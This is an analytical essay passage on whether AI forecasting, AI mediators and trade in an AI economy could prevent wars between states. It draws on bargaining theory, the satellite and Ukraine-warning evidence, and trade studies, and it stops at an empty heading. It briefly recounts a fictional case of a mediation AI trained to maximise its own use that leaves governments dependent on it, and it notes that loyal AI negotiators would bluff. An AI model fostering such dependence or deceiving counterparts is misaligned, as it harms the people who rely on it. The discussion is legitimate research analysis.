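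These two limits rule out certainty, but a peaceful settlement requires only that both sides accept similar odds. Fearon's third point is a more serious problem for Kreps. Military forecasts usually concern events for which no real test data exist, so AI would have to rely on simulations full of assumptions and simplifications. AI might improve those simulations, but governments would find it very hard to tell whether the new forecasts were better or badly misleading.

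A government has little reason to accept an unwelcome forecast that nobody can check. Suppose B thinks A has a 0.6 chance of winning, and a shared system estimates 0.8. If B accepted the higher figure, the smallest share that A could credibly demand would rise from 50 to 70. B could reasonably object that the system had never predicted a war between these two armies, and that it lacked some of B's information about its own army.

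### Why governments would conceal more

Governments would also try to become less predictable, because a rival that knew their limits could bargain harder. In a 2008 model, Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori showed that states that initially have no secrets may create some, for example by arming unpredictably and hiding the details. If two great powers both got better at forecasting and concealment, they might know no more about each other than before. A great power facing a weaker opponent would probably learn more, since the opponent would have fewer ways to hide.

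Armies can interfere with the sensors that forecasts depend on. Stephen Biddle, Ivan Oelrich and Paul van Hooft concluded that large numbers of satellites would not make the battlefield transparent if land forces jammed and dazzled the satellites from the ground, according to SIWPS, a war studies institute at Columbia University.

Some secrets are hard to share even when sharing them might prevent a war. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, describe this problem for military capabilities that work only while they are secret. If a state reveals one, its rival can develop a countermeasure, but if the state keeps it hidden, the rival underestimates its strength and has no reason to offer better terms.

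Suppose A and B dispute territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. A believes it would win with probability 0.6, so it wants at least 50. But B has a secret way to disable A's communications, which cuts A's real chance to 0.35. War is then worth 65 − 10 = 55 to B, and no division of the territory gives A 50 and B 55. If B revealed the secret and A repaired the weakness, A's chance of winning would return to 0.6 and B could get no more than 50 in a settlement. B therefore does better by keeping the secret and fighting. An AI forecast that included everything except this secret would not prevent the war.

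States do sometimes reveal such capabilities. Green and Long find that they are more likely to do so when they could duplicate the capability and when the rival might not be able to counter it. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, adds that a state might reveal a secret during a crisis as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. AI could make states less willing to reveal their capabilities if it helped rivals find countermeasures faster.

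### When better information hurts the side that has it

Accurate information can leave a government worse off if its opponent knows the government has it. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues show this in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) with a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender faces one of two equally likely situations and can either guess which it is or decline to guess. At the same time, the attacker chooses left or right. The table gives the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second.

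| Defender's action | Attacker chooses left | Attacker chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without advice, a defender who guessed would be wrong half the time and lose 3 or 4 on average, so the defender declines to guess. The attacker expects this and chooses right, which gives the defender 3.

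Now suppose an AI system privately tells the defender which situation it faces. Whatever the attacker chooses, the defender does better by guessing correctly than by declining, so it guesses. The attacker knows about the AI system, expects a correct guess and chooses left. The defender gets 2, less than it got without the advice. It would do better if the attacker believed a promise to ignore the AI, but the attacker has no reason to believe one.

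Another of their games is closer to Kreps's proposal, because the AI can publish information that everyone can verify. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the attacker does not know which, it makes a minor attack, and the defender gets a payoff of 2. If the AI proves that the defender is strong, the attacker stays away and the defender gets 3. An AI system that serves the defender would always publish proof of strength if it had any. But the attacker would then take silence as a sign of weakness and launch a major attack, leaving the defender with −10. The defender's average payoff would fall from 2 to −3.5.

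The weak defender in this game cannot offer concessions, but real governments can, so a state whose weakness was exposed might lose territory without a war. The game still shows a problem with a voluntary forecasting system. Strong states would have good reason to join and prove their strength, while weak states would want to stay out, and their absence would suggest that they were weak.

### Evidence from reconnaissance satellites

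Reconnaissance satellites provide the closest real test of whether seeing more of a rival makes war less likely. Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, argues that the satellites gave the United States and the Soviet Union more information about each other than ever before, ended the intelligence shortage of the early Cold War and made coexistence easier. This fits Kreps's account of the years before 1962, although the two governments also changed their nuclear forces and diplomacy after the Cuban crisis.

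The political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke tested the idea more systematically in a 2021 article, *Spying from Space*. They combined new data on which countries had reconnaissance satellites with records of militarised disputes between states from 1950 to 2010. In their summary for the Lowy Institute, they report that countries able to spy from space were less likely to suffer an attack as part of a major dispute. The difference remained statistically significant after they accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the effect was not necessarily large.

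Many of the countries that had satellites also had nuclear weapons and advanced armed forces, and statistical controls may not fully separate the effect of satellites from that of other strengths. The study also covers only about a decade in which commercial imagery was widely available, so it offers limited evidence about a world in which almost everyone can see troop movements.

Early and Gartzke attribute the effect mainly to the loss of surprise. An attacker that knows its preparations are visible has less to gain from attacking, and a defender with satellites has less reason to strike first out of fear. In the bargaining model, this reduces the advantage of moving first. Kreps hopes AI forecasts would bring the two sides' estimates of a long war closer together, but the loss of surprise does not necessarily do that.

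Information from satellites is unusually easy to use in diplomacy because governments can discuss a satellite's images without losing the source. The satellite keeps working after everyone knows about it. When a government reveals that it has broken into a rival's computers, the rival fixes the weakness and the government loses its access. AI forecasts that relied on satellite images would share the satellite's advantage. If a forecast relied on stolen messages, a government could not explain why it deserved belief without endangering the source.

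### The warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine

Writing in Good Authority in January 2022, as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, Early and Gartzke applied their argument to the crisis. They wrote that satellites had made a surprise invasion impossible, and that the size of the force Russia would need without surprise might make President Vladimir Putin hesitate. They added that satellites could show what Russia was doing but not why. Russia invaded the following month.

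The United States had been watching for such an attack since the previous spring. According to the Taipei Times (2026), intelligence about a possible military operation in April 2021 alarmed President Joe Biden enough that he phoned Putin, called for de-escalation and proposed a summit. NDTV reports that at the end of October, the CIA and Britain's MI6 sent memos to Kyiv with new evidence that Russia was preparing to invade. Many allied officials remained sceptical. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, later said that the Americans had not withheld anything that would have changed the sceptics' minds.

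*Guardian* journalists later spoke to more than 100 intelligence officials and other sources. They found that most of Europe, including Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had dismissed the warnings, according to *How CIA and MI6 warned of Russian invasion* (*Censor.NET*). Biden also sent the CIA director to warn Putin.

Writing in 360info after Russia invaded Ukraine, Early and Gartzke note that the United States and Britain sometimes predicted how, when and where Russia would attack, which forced Russian commanders to change their plans. They compare satellites to security cameras, which deter some criminals but not all. This is a fair defence of their statistical finding, but it gives little support to the claim that better information would end miscalculation altogether.

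American intelligence could not report a final decision that Putin had not yet made. The CIA concluded in December 2021 that he had not committed to invading Ukraine, and it maintained that view through January, current and former officials told The Intercept (2022). The officials believed he decided only just before the attack. Better forecasting could have improved estimates of what he was likely to do, but he could still have changed his mind.

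The warnings concerned whether Russia would attack, but in the bargaining model a settlement depends mainly on what each side expects from the fighting. Many of the American officials who foresaw the invasion also expected Kyiv to fall quickly. An accurate forecast of Ukrainian resistance might have done more to deter Putin, but only if he had believed it. Zelenskyy had doubted a correct warning from friendly governments, and Putin would have had even less reason to trust a discouraging forecast from hostile ones.

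### AI forecasting in late 2026 and a test of the claim

AI systems have become good at predicting many political events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which compares human and AI predictions in an ongoing test called ForecastBench, reported in October 2025 that leading language models had overtaken ordinary members of the public. The models still trailed superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records, but the institute projected from the trend that the models would catch up around November 2026. Since models have continued to improve quickly, the best are probably now at or near that level.

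ForecastBench includes questions about armed conflict, such as whether the number of violent events in a country will rise. Researchers can score thousands of these predictions within months. Wars between great powers are too rare to test predictions this way, so a system that predicts protests or border clashes well might still misjudge whether one great power could defeat another. Fearon's objection about missing test data still applies, even if AI now matches the best human forecasters on more frequent events.

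A direct test would compare each government's private estimates of its chances and costs in a war before and after it received AI forecasts during a crisis. Researchers would check whether the two sides' estimates moved closer together and whether the dispute ended peacefully. Governments might not release such records for decades. In the meantime, researchers could repeat Lebow's study of miscalculation in uses of force since 1945. If Kreps is right, both the share of cases that involve miscalculation and the overall frequency of armed conflict should fall as governments adopt better forecasting. If miscalculation became rarer but governments fought just as often, they would be going to war with a clearer idea of the consequences.

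## The claim that AI negotiators and mediators could settle any dispute

Two governments that agree about how a war would go still have to find terms that both will accept. Human diplomats can compare only a few possible treaties, and they sometimes misunderstand each other or leak secrets. An AI negotiator could compare millions of treaties, and an AI mediator could use each side's secrets without revealing them to the other. These abilities should prevent wars if wars begin because diplomacy fails.

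### What AI could add to a negotiation

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues set out an early version of this case in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). They urged AI researchers to work on helping people and machines find ways to benefit jointly, and named peace as one of the global problems at stake. They thought AI could act as a trustworthy mediator, search for deals by making and revising offers, and help write contracts in which each side's duties depend on what the other does. New cryptographic methods could let a party use a secret for one narrow purpose while otherwise keeping it private. Two governments might then learn whether any settlement was acceptable to both without revealing their minimum terms to each other.

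In *TASRA*, a survey of the ways AI could harm society, Critch and Russell (2023) consider it conceivable but "a long shot" that AI could broker peace treaties. They propose starting with a video game. Bob has the controller but does not know the goal, while Alice knows the goal but has no controller. Alice loses points if she writes her own message to Bob, but not if she sends one suggested by an AI assistant. In a later version, Alice and Bob would have different goals, and the assistant could propose a contract to both.

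AI would help most in disputes that involve many issues. Suppose A and B both claim a port and a holy site. A values the port at 70 and the site at 30, and B values them the other way round. If they shared both places equally, each side would get 50, but if A took the port and B the site, each would get 70. Even if each government wrongly thought it had a 75 per cent chance of winning both places in a war, and expected to lose the equivalent of 10 in the fighting, it would value war at only 65 and would prefer the trade. Human diplomats could find this trade easily, but they might miss a similar one among two hundred issues.

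Talk alone can help more when governments are unsure of each other's aims than when they are hiding their strength or resolve. *Policy bargaining and militarized conflict* finds that it can bring peace when each government is unsure which policy the other prefers.

AI could also draft contracts that make use of disagreements about the future. Suppose A is 80 per cent sure that the next census will show a majority of its own people in a disputed region, and B is 80 per cent sure that it will not. A treaty could give 70 per cent of the region to whichever side turns out to be right. Each government would then expect to get 62 per cent on average. Critch and Russell point out that such a deal is a bet, which can be good for only one party. A mediator may be taking advantage of one side's mistake if it proposes the deal, but may lose the agreement if it doesn't. This kind of contract cannot settle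 a disagreement about who would win a war, because nobody learns the answer without fighting.

A badly trained AI mediator could do harm. In a fictional story by Critch and Russell, developers train mediation software to increase use of the product. The software settles small disputes in ways that please the officials involved, but the agreements become so complicated that governments cannot conduct foreign policy without it. Trade slowly declines and wars become more frequent.

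Training AI negotiators well would not remove the conflict between their governments. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents that faithfully serve their own sides can still come into conflict if those sides want different things. A loyal AI negotiator would bluff whenever that helped its government.

### What no procedure can guarantee

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that some worthwhile deals must fail however well people negotiate. Their theorem concerns a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an item is worth to them, and who can't be sure that any price would benefit both. No voluntary procedure can then guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, unless an outsider adds money. Buyers who value the item highly and sellers who value it little will admit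 this only if honesty gets them a good price, and rewarding both sides for honesty would cost more than the sales are worth.

For example, suppose each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Even under the best possible procedure, the buyer and seller trade only if the buyer values the item at least 25 more than the seller does. About 44 per cent of the sales that would benefit both never happen, though these are the sales from which the two would gain the least.

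*Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) uses similar methods to study war. Agreement is easier than in trade in one respect, because both governments know from the start that some settlement would be better for them than fighting. But it is also harder because a government can see the final terms and go to war instead, whereas a buyer who signs a contract has to honour it.

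Fey and Ramsay call their results "game-free" because they apply to any procedure, including direct talks, arbitration and mediation. The proof replaces the governments' procedure with an imaginary machine. Each government privately reports what it knows to the machine, which then produces the same outcome as the original procedure. If the governments' original strategies were in equilibrium, so that neither could gain by changing its own, then neither can gain by lying to the machine. So if no such machine can guarantee peace, no negotiator can either, however intelligent.

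How much an AI mediator can achieve depends on what the governments are unsure about. Suppose governments A and B both claim a territory worth 100. Both know that A would win a war over it with probability 0.6, but neither knows how much the war would cost the other. An arbitrator needs no special intelligence to propose that A take 60 and B take 40. Both would accept, because war would give each side the same share on average, minus its costs.

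But a determined government may not want such a procedure. Fey and Ramsay prove that any procedure that guarantees peace must give a government the same settlement on average whether it is determined or reluctant to fight, because otherwise a reluctant government would pretend to be determined. In the earlier example where only B knew its own costs, A could expect 75 from demanding the whole territory but only 60 from the arbitrator, so A would rather make its own demand.

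Uncertainty about strength is a more serious obstacle. Suppose two governments dispute something worth 100 to each. Each army is strong with probability 0.6 and weak with probability 0.4, and only its own government knows which. Evenly matched armies have equal chances, a strong army beats a weak one 80 per cent of the time, and each side loses 10 by fighting. A strong government would win 62 per cent of the time, so war is worth 62 minus 10, or 52, to it. If a procedure guaranteed peace, a weak government could claim to be strong without any risk, so the procedure would have to give weak and strong governments the same average share. Each side would therefore need an average share of at least 52, but there is only 100 to divide.

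No procedure can guarantee peace here unless war costs the two sides at least 24 in total. A rich outsider could make up the shortfall by paying them 4, and Fey and Ramsay suggest that a superpower or an international organisation might do this. But if automated forces cut the cost of war to 5 for each side, each strong government would need 57 and the payment would rise to 14. Better negotiators would not change these figures.

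### What a mediator can add

A mediator can make war less likely even when no procedure can rule it out. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) shows that a mediator who can only make recommendations can do as well as an arbitrator with the power to enforce decisions. The mediator does this by keeping a strong government from learning that its opponent is weak.

Suppose first that the two governments in the last example tell each other openly and truthfully how strong they are. A strong government that learns its opponent is weak will insist on 70, which is what it would expect to get by fighting. To stop weak governments from claiming to be strong, two governments that both claim to be strong must go to war five times out of six and share the territory equally the rest of the time.

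A mediator would instead hear both reports in private. If one side is strong and the other weak, the mediator recommends a 70 to 30 split two-thirds of the time and an equal split the other third. If both are strong, it recommends an equal split four times out of nine and lets the talks fail the other five. A strong government that is offered half therefore cannot tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. The opponent has a two-thirds chance of being strong, which makes war worth exactly 50, the same as the offer, so the government has no reason to refuse.

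The table compares these procedures. Without talks, strong governments demand 70, weak ones demand 30, and two weak governments share what is left. The last column gives the difference between what a strong government and a weak one can expect.

| Procedure | Chance of war | Advantage of having a strong army |
|---|---|---|
| No talks | 36% | 14 |
| Open and truthful announcements | 30% | 15 |
| Confidential mediation | 20% | 10 |

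An arbitrator who could enforce decisions would not get the chance of war below 20 per cent either. Hörner and colleagues stress that the benefit of mediation depends on secrecy, because open talks cannot hide one side's weakness from the other. Mediation does not always help. If each army were strong with probability 0.5 instead of 0.6, the chance of war would be 25 per cent with either the mediator or open announcements.

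An AI mediator might have an advantage over a human one if both governments could inspect it and confirm that it did not leak information. But it would have to let some disputes that it could have settled end in war. When both governments are strong, each would get 50 from an equal split and only 40 from war, so a mediator designed only to prevent war would always recommend the split. Weak governments would then claim to be strong, and the scheme would stop working. Both governments would have to believe that the mediator would let the talks fail, and that they would not quickly make a deal of their own after the talks failed.

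People may also lie more than the theory assumes. In a laboratory test of this kind of mediation, subjects were more truthful with a mediator than with each other, but they did not reach peace more often, even when the mediator was a computer running the theoretically best programme. One possible reason is that, with the numbers above, a strong government gains nothing by accepting half instead of fighting, so even a little lying by weak governments would make it refuse.

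Better ways of settling disputes can also change how heavily governments arm. In the example, open talks reduce the chance of war from 36 to 30 per cent, but they increase the advantage of a strong army from 14 to 15. Being strong becomes less dangerous because two strong governments no longer always fight. A government that could build a strong army at a cost of 14.5 would therefore do so only if it expected open talks. In models where governments choose how heavily to arm, the extra arming can outweigh the benefit of open talks and make war more likely overall. Confidential mediation can avoid this problem because it gives weak governments better terms.

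### Programs that can read each other's code

AI negotiators might be able to prove what they will do and what they know, which governments cannot. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied programs that read each other's code before they act. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) explains his idea with a game that can represent the temptation to launch a surprise attack. If both sides hold back, each gets 2, and if both attack, each gets 1. If only one attacks, it gets 3 and its victim gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so two ordinary players both attack.

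Now suppose each side lets a program decide. The program holds back if the other side's program has identical code, and attacks otherwise. If both sides choose this program, both hold back and get 2. A side that switched to any other program would face an attack and get at most 1. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium, meaning neither side can gain by replacing its program.

Peace that depends on exactly matching code is fragile, since a harmless difference in formatting would lead to war. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that avoid this by using mathematical logic to reason about what the other program will do. They can cooperate with programs written differently, and they never cooperate with one that attacks. Real systems would usually see only part of each other's workings. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*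 (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with the same type of game, in which programs could sustain more cooperation as they learned more about each other.

These programs solve a problem of trust, and DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, extend the idea to cases where the two sides also have secrets. In their example, country 1 does not know whether country 2 has a strong army. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 would launch a sneak attack if it knew the weak point, but not if it had to guess. A strong country 2 may therefore refuse the inspection, and the two may fight because country 1 underestimates it.

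DiGiovanni and Clifton propose programs that disclose a secret only if the other side's program meets certain conditions. Country 2's program would show how strong country 2 is only to a program that had bound country 1 not to attack the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, with such programs, any outcome can be an equilibrium if each side gets at least as much as it could secure while the other was punishing it. These outcomes include settlements that avoid war entirely.

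Their result relies on abilities that governments in Fey and Ramsay's model lack, so the two results are consistent. In the two-army example, governments that could prove their strength but could not bind themselves would never need to fight, but a strong government would still insist on 70 from a weak one. The advantage of a strong army would rise to at least 20, giving governments more reason to arm than under any procedure in the table. If governments could also bind themselves before learning each other's strength, a strong government would accept a promise of 55 against a weak opponent and 50 against a strong one. It would then get 52 on average, as much as from war, and the advantage of a strong army would fall to 5.

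DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a practical version. Two programs that each simulate the other before acting could loop forever, so their program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, which eventually ends the loop. This makes it slightly exploitable. If the probability is 1 per cent, a cheater can gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game.

The assumptions are that nobody can fake a disclosure, that both sides start with the same estimates of what the other's secrets might be, and that each can confirm that the code it has read really controls the other side's behaviour. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledged that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of 2023 met these standards. Large AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers rather than readable rules, so it may be hard to find a commitment in them.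 Goldstein expects misjudgements to be more likely in a conflict between AI and humanity because AI systems are opaque and their capabilities are hard to measure. Two states that relied on such systems could have the same problem.

A government would also have to give up the power to overrule its program. If a president can cancel the program's orders and attack anyway, the other side learns little from its code about what the president will do. Without that power, software would control the armed forces during a crisis. Few governments would accept this, and it would be dangerous if the software had a fault.

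To protect secrets, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each AI agent place a copy of itself in a sealed computer. The copies would inspect each other and report only what their commitments required. If a copy tried to send out information that the other side had withheld, the computer would delete everything. This might have helped in the earlier example, where B had a secret way to disable A's communications. B's copy could have shown A's copy that A's real chance of winning was 0.35 rather than 0.6, and the two sides could have agreed on terms without revealing the method.

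But a government that expected at least 50 and was advised to accept 35 would know from those terms that its forces had a serious weakness, and would start looking for it. If A repaired its communications, it would want a better deal, and the settlement might not last.

### Commitments that collide

The power to make binding commitments can also cause wars. In the original territory example, where the bargaining range is 50 to 70, suppose A and B would settle at 60 to 40 without commitments. Each can programme its forces in advance to fight unless it gets 5 more than that, so 65 for A or 45 for B. If only one does so, the other gives way. If both do, their demands total 110 out of 100 and they must fight, even though they agree about the odds.

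If the two governments decide at the same moment, in one equilibrium each makes the commitment half the time, so both commit, and go to war, in a quarter of cases. Larger demands make war more likely. If A could commit to 69 and B to 49, each would commit 90 per cent of the time in the corresponding equilibrium, and they would fight in 81 per cent of cases. Giving way would then be only slightly better for a government than war, so it would have almost no reason to keep that option open.

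There are also equilibria in which only one side commits and there is no war, but each government wants to be the one that commits. This creates a race to commit first, and a government might do so before it has tested its software or learned what its rival has done.

Conditional commitments like those DiGiovanni and Clifton describe could prevent such a clash, because each program would read the other before fixing its demands. This works only if the programs can understand each other. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that revealing strategies or code may be impractical and that different systems may be incompatible. Rival military powers seem especially likely to have this problem because they develop their systems in secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton also warn that programs may fail to cooperate if they aim at different outcomes that could each be considered fair.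 For example, A's program might insist on dividing territory according to military strength, and B's on equal shares.

Hammond and colleagues list extortion and rigid or mistaken commitments among the risks from interacting AI systems. They suggest research on limiting the systems' ability to commit and on keeping people involved in decisions. These precautions would make conflict less likely, but they would also make an AI system's promises less credible. The same ability to commit lets a program promise not to attack and threaten to attack unless it gets its way.

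### Testing AI negotiators

Training an AI system to negotiate well for one side does not necessarily lead to more agreements. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a 2017 experiment by Mike Lewis and colleagues. It compared a negotiating program trained to imitate people with one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. The second program reached agreement with human partners less often than the first. This fits the bargaining model, in which larger demands carry a greater risk of failure.

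Models have improved greatly since 2017, and today's might judge better when to stop pushing. Still, such experiments differ greatly from bargaining between states. A program that fails to reach agreement in the laboratory loses a few points, while a government can respond by seizing what it wanted. Governments also have to win domestic support for an agreement, and they may face the same opponent again for decades.

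Researchers could use the two-army example to test directly the claim that AI could settle any dispute. They would privately tell each of two AI negotiators whether its army was strong, give it no way to prove this, and reward it only for what its own side obtained. According to the theory, at least 20 per cent of the disputes must end in war once both sides have settled on their best strategies. If advanced models settled almost all of them, the researchers would replace one negotiator with a more deceptive version. If that version got better terms, the original peace had depended on honesty that a real government would have reason to abandon. If deception brought no advantage and war stayed rare, the theory or one of its assumptions would be wrong.

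Evidence from real disputes would take longer to gather but would be more relevant. If AI negotiators mainly help by finding overlooked trades, governments that use them should settle complex disputes over borders, fisheries and sanctions more often. The stronger claim, that AI could settle any dispute, requires the same improvement where each side is unsure of the other's military strength and war would do little damage to either side. Researchers would also have to record how much governments spent on arms, since fewer negotiations could fail even as disputes between heavily armed states became more common.

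## The claim that trade in an AI economy makes war too costly

In the example of the two armies, no procedure could guarantee peace unless war cost the two sides at least 24 in total. Trade could account for some of that cost, because a war between trading partners also disrupts their trade. If AI made economies more interdependent, so that each would lose heavily if trade with the other stopped, war might become too expensive for any power to start.

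The idea is much older than AI. Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that trade led naturally to peace, and Norman Angell made a similar case shortly before the First World War. The economist Garett Jones has applied the idea to machines far more capable than people. According to the LessWrong post *agi and war*, he reasons that powerful actors today usually gain more by trading with weak ones than by destroying them, so even more powerful ones might do the same. Jones was writing about AI and humanity rather than rival states. *AI Governance*, a 2018 research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, comes closer to the question of war between powers. It predicts that advanced AI will greatly increase both what countries could gain by cooperating and what they could lose by failing to.

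### How trade could prevent a war

In the earlier case, only B knew whether war would cost it 10 or 40, and A did better on average by demanding the whole territory and accepting an even chance of war. If war would also end their trade, and each side would lose 4 as a result, the most A can demand without risking war rises from 70 to 74, and the average value to A of demanding everything falls from 75 to 73. A therefore does better with the safer demand, which B accepts, and there is no war.

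The effect on B is less favorable if only B depends on the trade. The table shows what happens as B's dependence grows, excluding what B earns from trade in peacetime.

| B's loss if trade stops | A's demand | Chance of war | B's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% | 15 |
| 2 | 100 | 50% | 14 |
| 6 | 76 | 0% | 24 |
| 20 | 90 | 0% | 10 |

Some dependence helps B here because A then stops gambling. Beyond that point, A asks for more, and B has to make concessions to keep the peace. This helps explain why theorists have been less confident than many economists about the benefits of trade. Schneider and Barbieri (1999), in *Globalization and Peace*, found that most of the recent formal models predicted that trade would have a negligible effect on conflict, and one important model predicted that it could make conflict worse.

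Trade also gives companies a reason to oppose war. According to *On Economic Interdependence and War* (Morelli and Sonno, 2017), McDonald argued in a 2009 study of this "capitalist peace" that business opposition restrains governments most when trade barriers are low and the state owns little of the economy. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has argued publicly against American limits on its sales to China. But a company that earned most of its money from its own government would have much less reason to object.

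Governments can also use economic ties to show resolve without moving troops. A government that threatens a rival may frighten investors and lose foreign capital. If it persists despite such losses, it credibly signals that it cares about the dispute. Stopping sales of chips or minerals could send a similar signal, provided it also hurt the seller.

The claim assumes that war interrupts trade, and the evidence is mixed. *Rivalries war and trade* lists two studies that found little or no disruption and three that found significant losses, though most covered short periods and few countries. Newer estimates suggest large losses. In *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026) found that armed conflict and hostility over trade both reduce commerce, while routine diplomatic quarrels have no effect. They estimate that worsening relations over the past decade have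 put about $334 billion of trade at risk, half of it between the United States and China.

### The statistical record

Katherine Barbieri challenged the claim that trade makes war less likely in *Economic Interdependence* (1996). She studied pairs of countries from 1870 to 1938, using data that included 270 militarised disputes and 14 wars. After allowing for shared borders, democracy, relative strength and alliances, she found that pairs with extensive economic ties had more disputes. She found no effect on wars, but with only 14 to study, she could easily have missed one. Trade was most likely to bring peace when the two partners depended on each other equally.

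Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure dependence. Barbieri used each country's trade with its partner as a share of its total trade, while John Oneal and Bruce Russett, who found that trade reduced conflict, compared it with national income. If a largely closed economy has an income of 100 and total trade of 4, half of it with one neighbour, that neighbour accounts for 50 per cent of its trade but only 2 per cent of its income, so war between them would do it little economic damage. In *Measure for Measure*, Gartzke and Li (2003) tested both measures and found that disputes were more common when the trade share was high but less common when trade was high relative to income. Income is the better basis for this argument because the argument depends on how much a war would hurt.

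In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Erik Gartzke extended the argument beyond trade. He argued that economic development, free markets and similar foreign-policy interests all make armed conflict less likely, and that together they explain the peace usually credited to democracy. On this view, two powers could trade less and still have strong economic reasons for peace if their investors remained heavily involved in each other's markets.

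Trade with the rest of the world may make war between two rivals more likely. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, argue that a country with many other suppliers and customers loses less by fighting any one trading partner. They tested this on conflicts from 1950 to 2000, using trade figures from four years before each observation so that a war would not distort them. They found that trade between two countries reduced their risk of conflict, while trade with everyone else increased it.

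For countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, the model put the average risk of a military conflict in 2000 at 4.46 per cent. If trade within each pair had stayed at its 1970 level, the risk would have been 4.81 per cent. If trade with everyone else had stayed at its 1970 level, it would have been 3.41 per cent. If both had stayed at their 1970 levels, it would have been 3.67 per cent, so on balance globalisation since 1970 raised the risk by about a fifth. The effects were extremely small for countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart, so the results are of limited use for judging the risk of war between the United States and China. The same theory predicts that globalisation makes a war involving the whole world less likely, since a country cannot replace all its trading partners at once.

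The harmful effect of outside trade was statistically stronger than the benefit of trade within the pair, which was significant only at the 10 per cent level in the main analysis. Martin and colleagues attribute the weaker result to poor trade data for countries in conflict. They also ran a check using changes in trade that came from European trade preferences for poor countries and had little to do with local quarrels. This check excluded the United States, Japan and the members of the European Union, so it offers little evidence about most rich powers.

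Morelli and Sonno combine the two effects in one measure, the trade between two countries as a share of all their imports. They find that a higher share goes with less conflict. This is hard to reconcile with Gartzke and Li's earlier findings that a similar share went with more conflict and that openness to trade in general went with peace. The combined measure also doesn't clearly support the warning about globalisation. Among close neighbours, trade within the median pair grew by 154 per cent relative to income between 1970 and 2000, while trade with everyone else grew by 60 per cent. Such a pair would have become more dependent on each other, which Morelli and Sonno associate with less conflict.

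Countries that get on well tend to trade more, so a correlation between trade and peace does not show that trade caused the peace. To better separate cause from effect, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, studied what happened when air transport became cheaper and better, which helped some pairs of countries much more than others. The sea route from Lithuania to Iraq is 14,000 kilometres, for example, while the direct flight is under 3,000. Germany and Norway gained little because they already had a short sea route.

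Feng and colleagues found, using data from 1962 to 2014, that trade reduced the probability and intensity of conflict. Doubling trade between two countries cut the probability by roughly 30 per cent, according to CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* (2026), which one of the researchers co-wrote. The opening of Soviet airspace in 1985 shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia and produced a similar result. Governments that traded more were also less likely to see each other as threatening rivals.

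This is the strongest evidence for the claim, but cheaper flights also bring tourists, students and business visitors, who might improve relations even if trade stayed the same. The size of the effect is also uncertain. If trade grew by 154 per cent and each doubling cut the risk of conflict by 30 per cent, the risk would fall by about 38 per cent. Martin and colleagues' figures for close neighbours imply a fall of only about 7 per cent.

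Wars between great powers are rare in all these datasets, and trade may not make war less likely for every kind of government. Morelli and Sonno cite research by Christopher Gelpi and Joseph Grieco in which the effect of interdependence disappeared or reversed depending on whether the countries were democracies. The average effect across all pairs of countries could therefore be a poor guide to relations between the United States and China.

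### Expectations of future trade

Even heavy trade does little to restrain a government that expects the trade to end anyway. In the table, B's loss of 6 was enough to prevent war. If both sides thought there was a 50% chance that A would soon stop trading, B would expect to lose only 3 in trade by going to war, and A would go back to demanding everything.

In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that the decisive factor is "a state's expectations of the future trade and investment environment" (quoted by H-Diplo, a network of diplomatic historians). A state that depends on trade and expects good access has much to lose by fighting. If it expects its partner to cut it off, it may fight while it still has the means, as in other preventive wars. Japan attacked the United States and the European colonies in December 1941, a few months after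 an American embargo had cut off most of its oil.

A trading partner may cut off a state that depends on it, either because it fears that trade is making that state too strong or because it runs short of the raw materials it exports. This creates a commitment problem, because the dependent state cannot be sure that its partner will keep a promise of continued access.

Copeland tested his theory on 40 episodes involving great powers between 1790 and 1991. Economic interdependence mattered in about 30 of them, and his theory fitted almost all of those. By his count, the realist view that dependence makes states insecure fitted about a third, and the liberal view that trade discourages war fitted a tenth.

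The low score for the liberal view comes partly from Copeland's choice of cases. Morelli and Sonno point out that he studied major conflicts but not similar situations that stayed peaceful. If trade had prevented a war in 1905, for example, his cases would not include it. Even *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, a review of his book, finds considerable evidence for both older theories. This criticism does not affect Copeland's point about timing, because a government deciding whether to fight can lose only the trade it would otherwise have had.

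### How AI could deepen dependence

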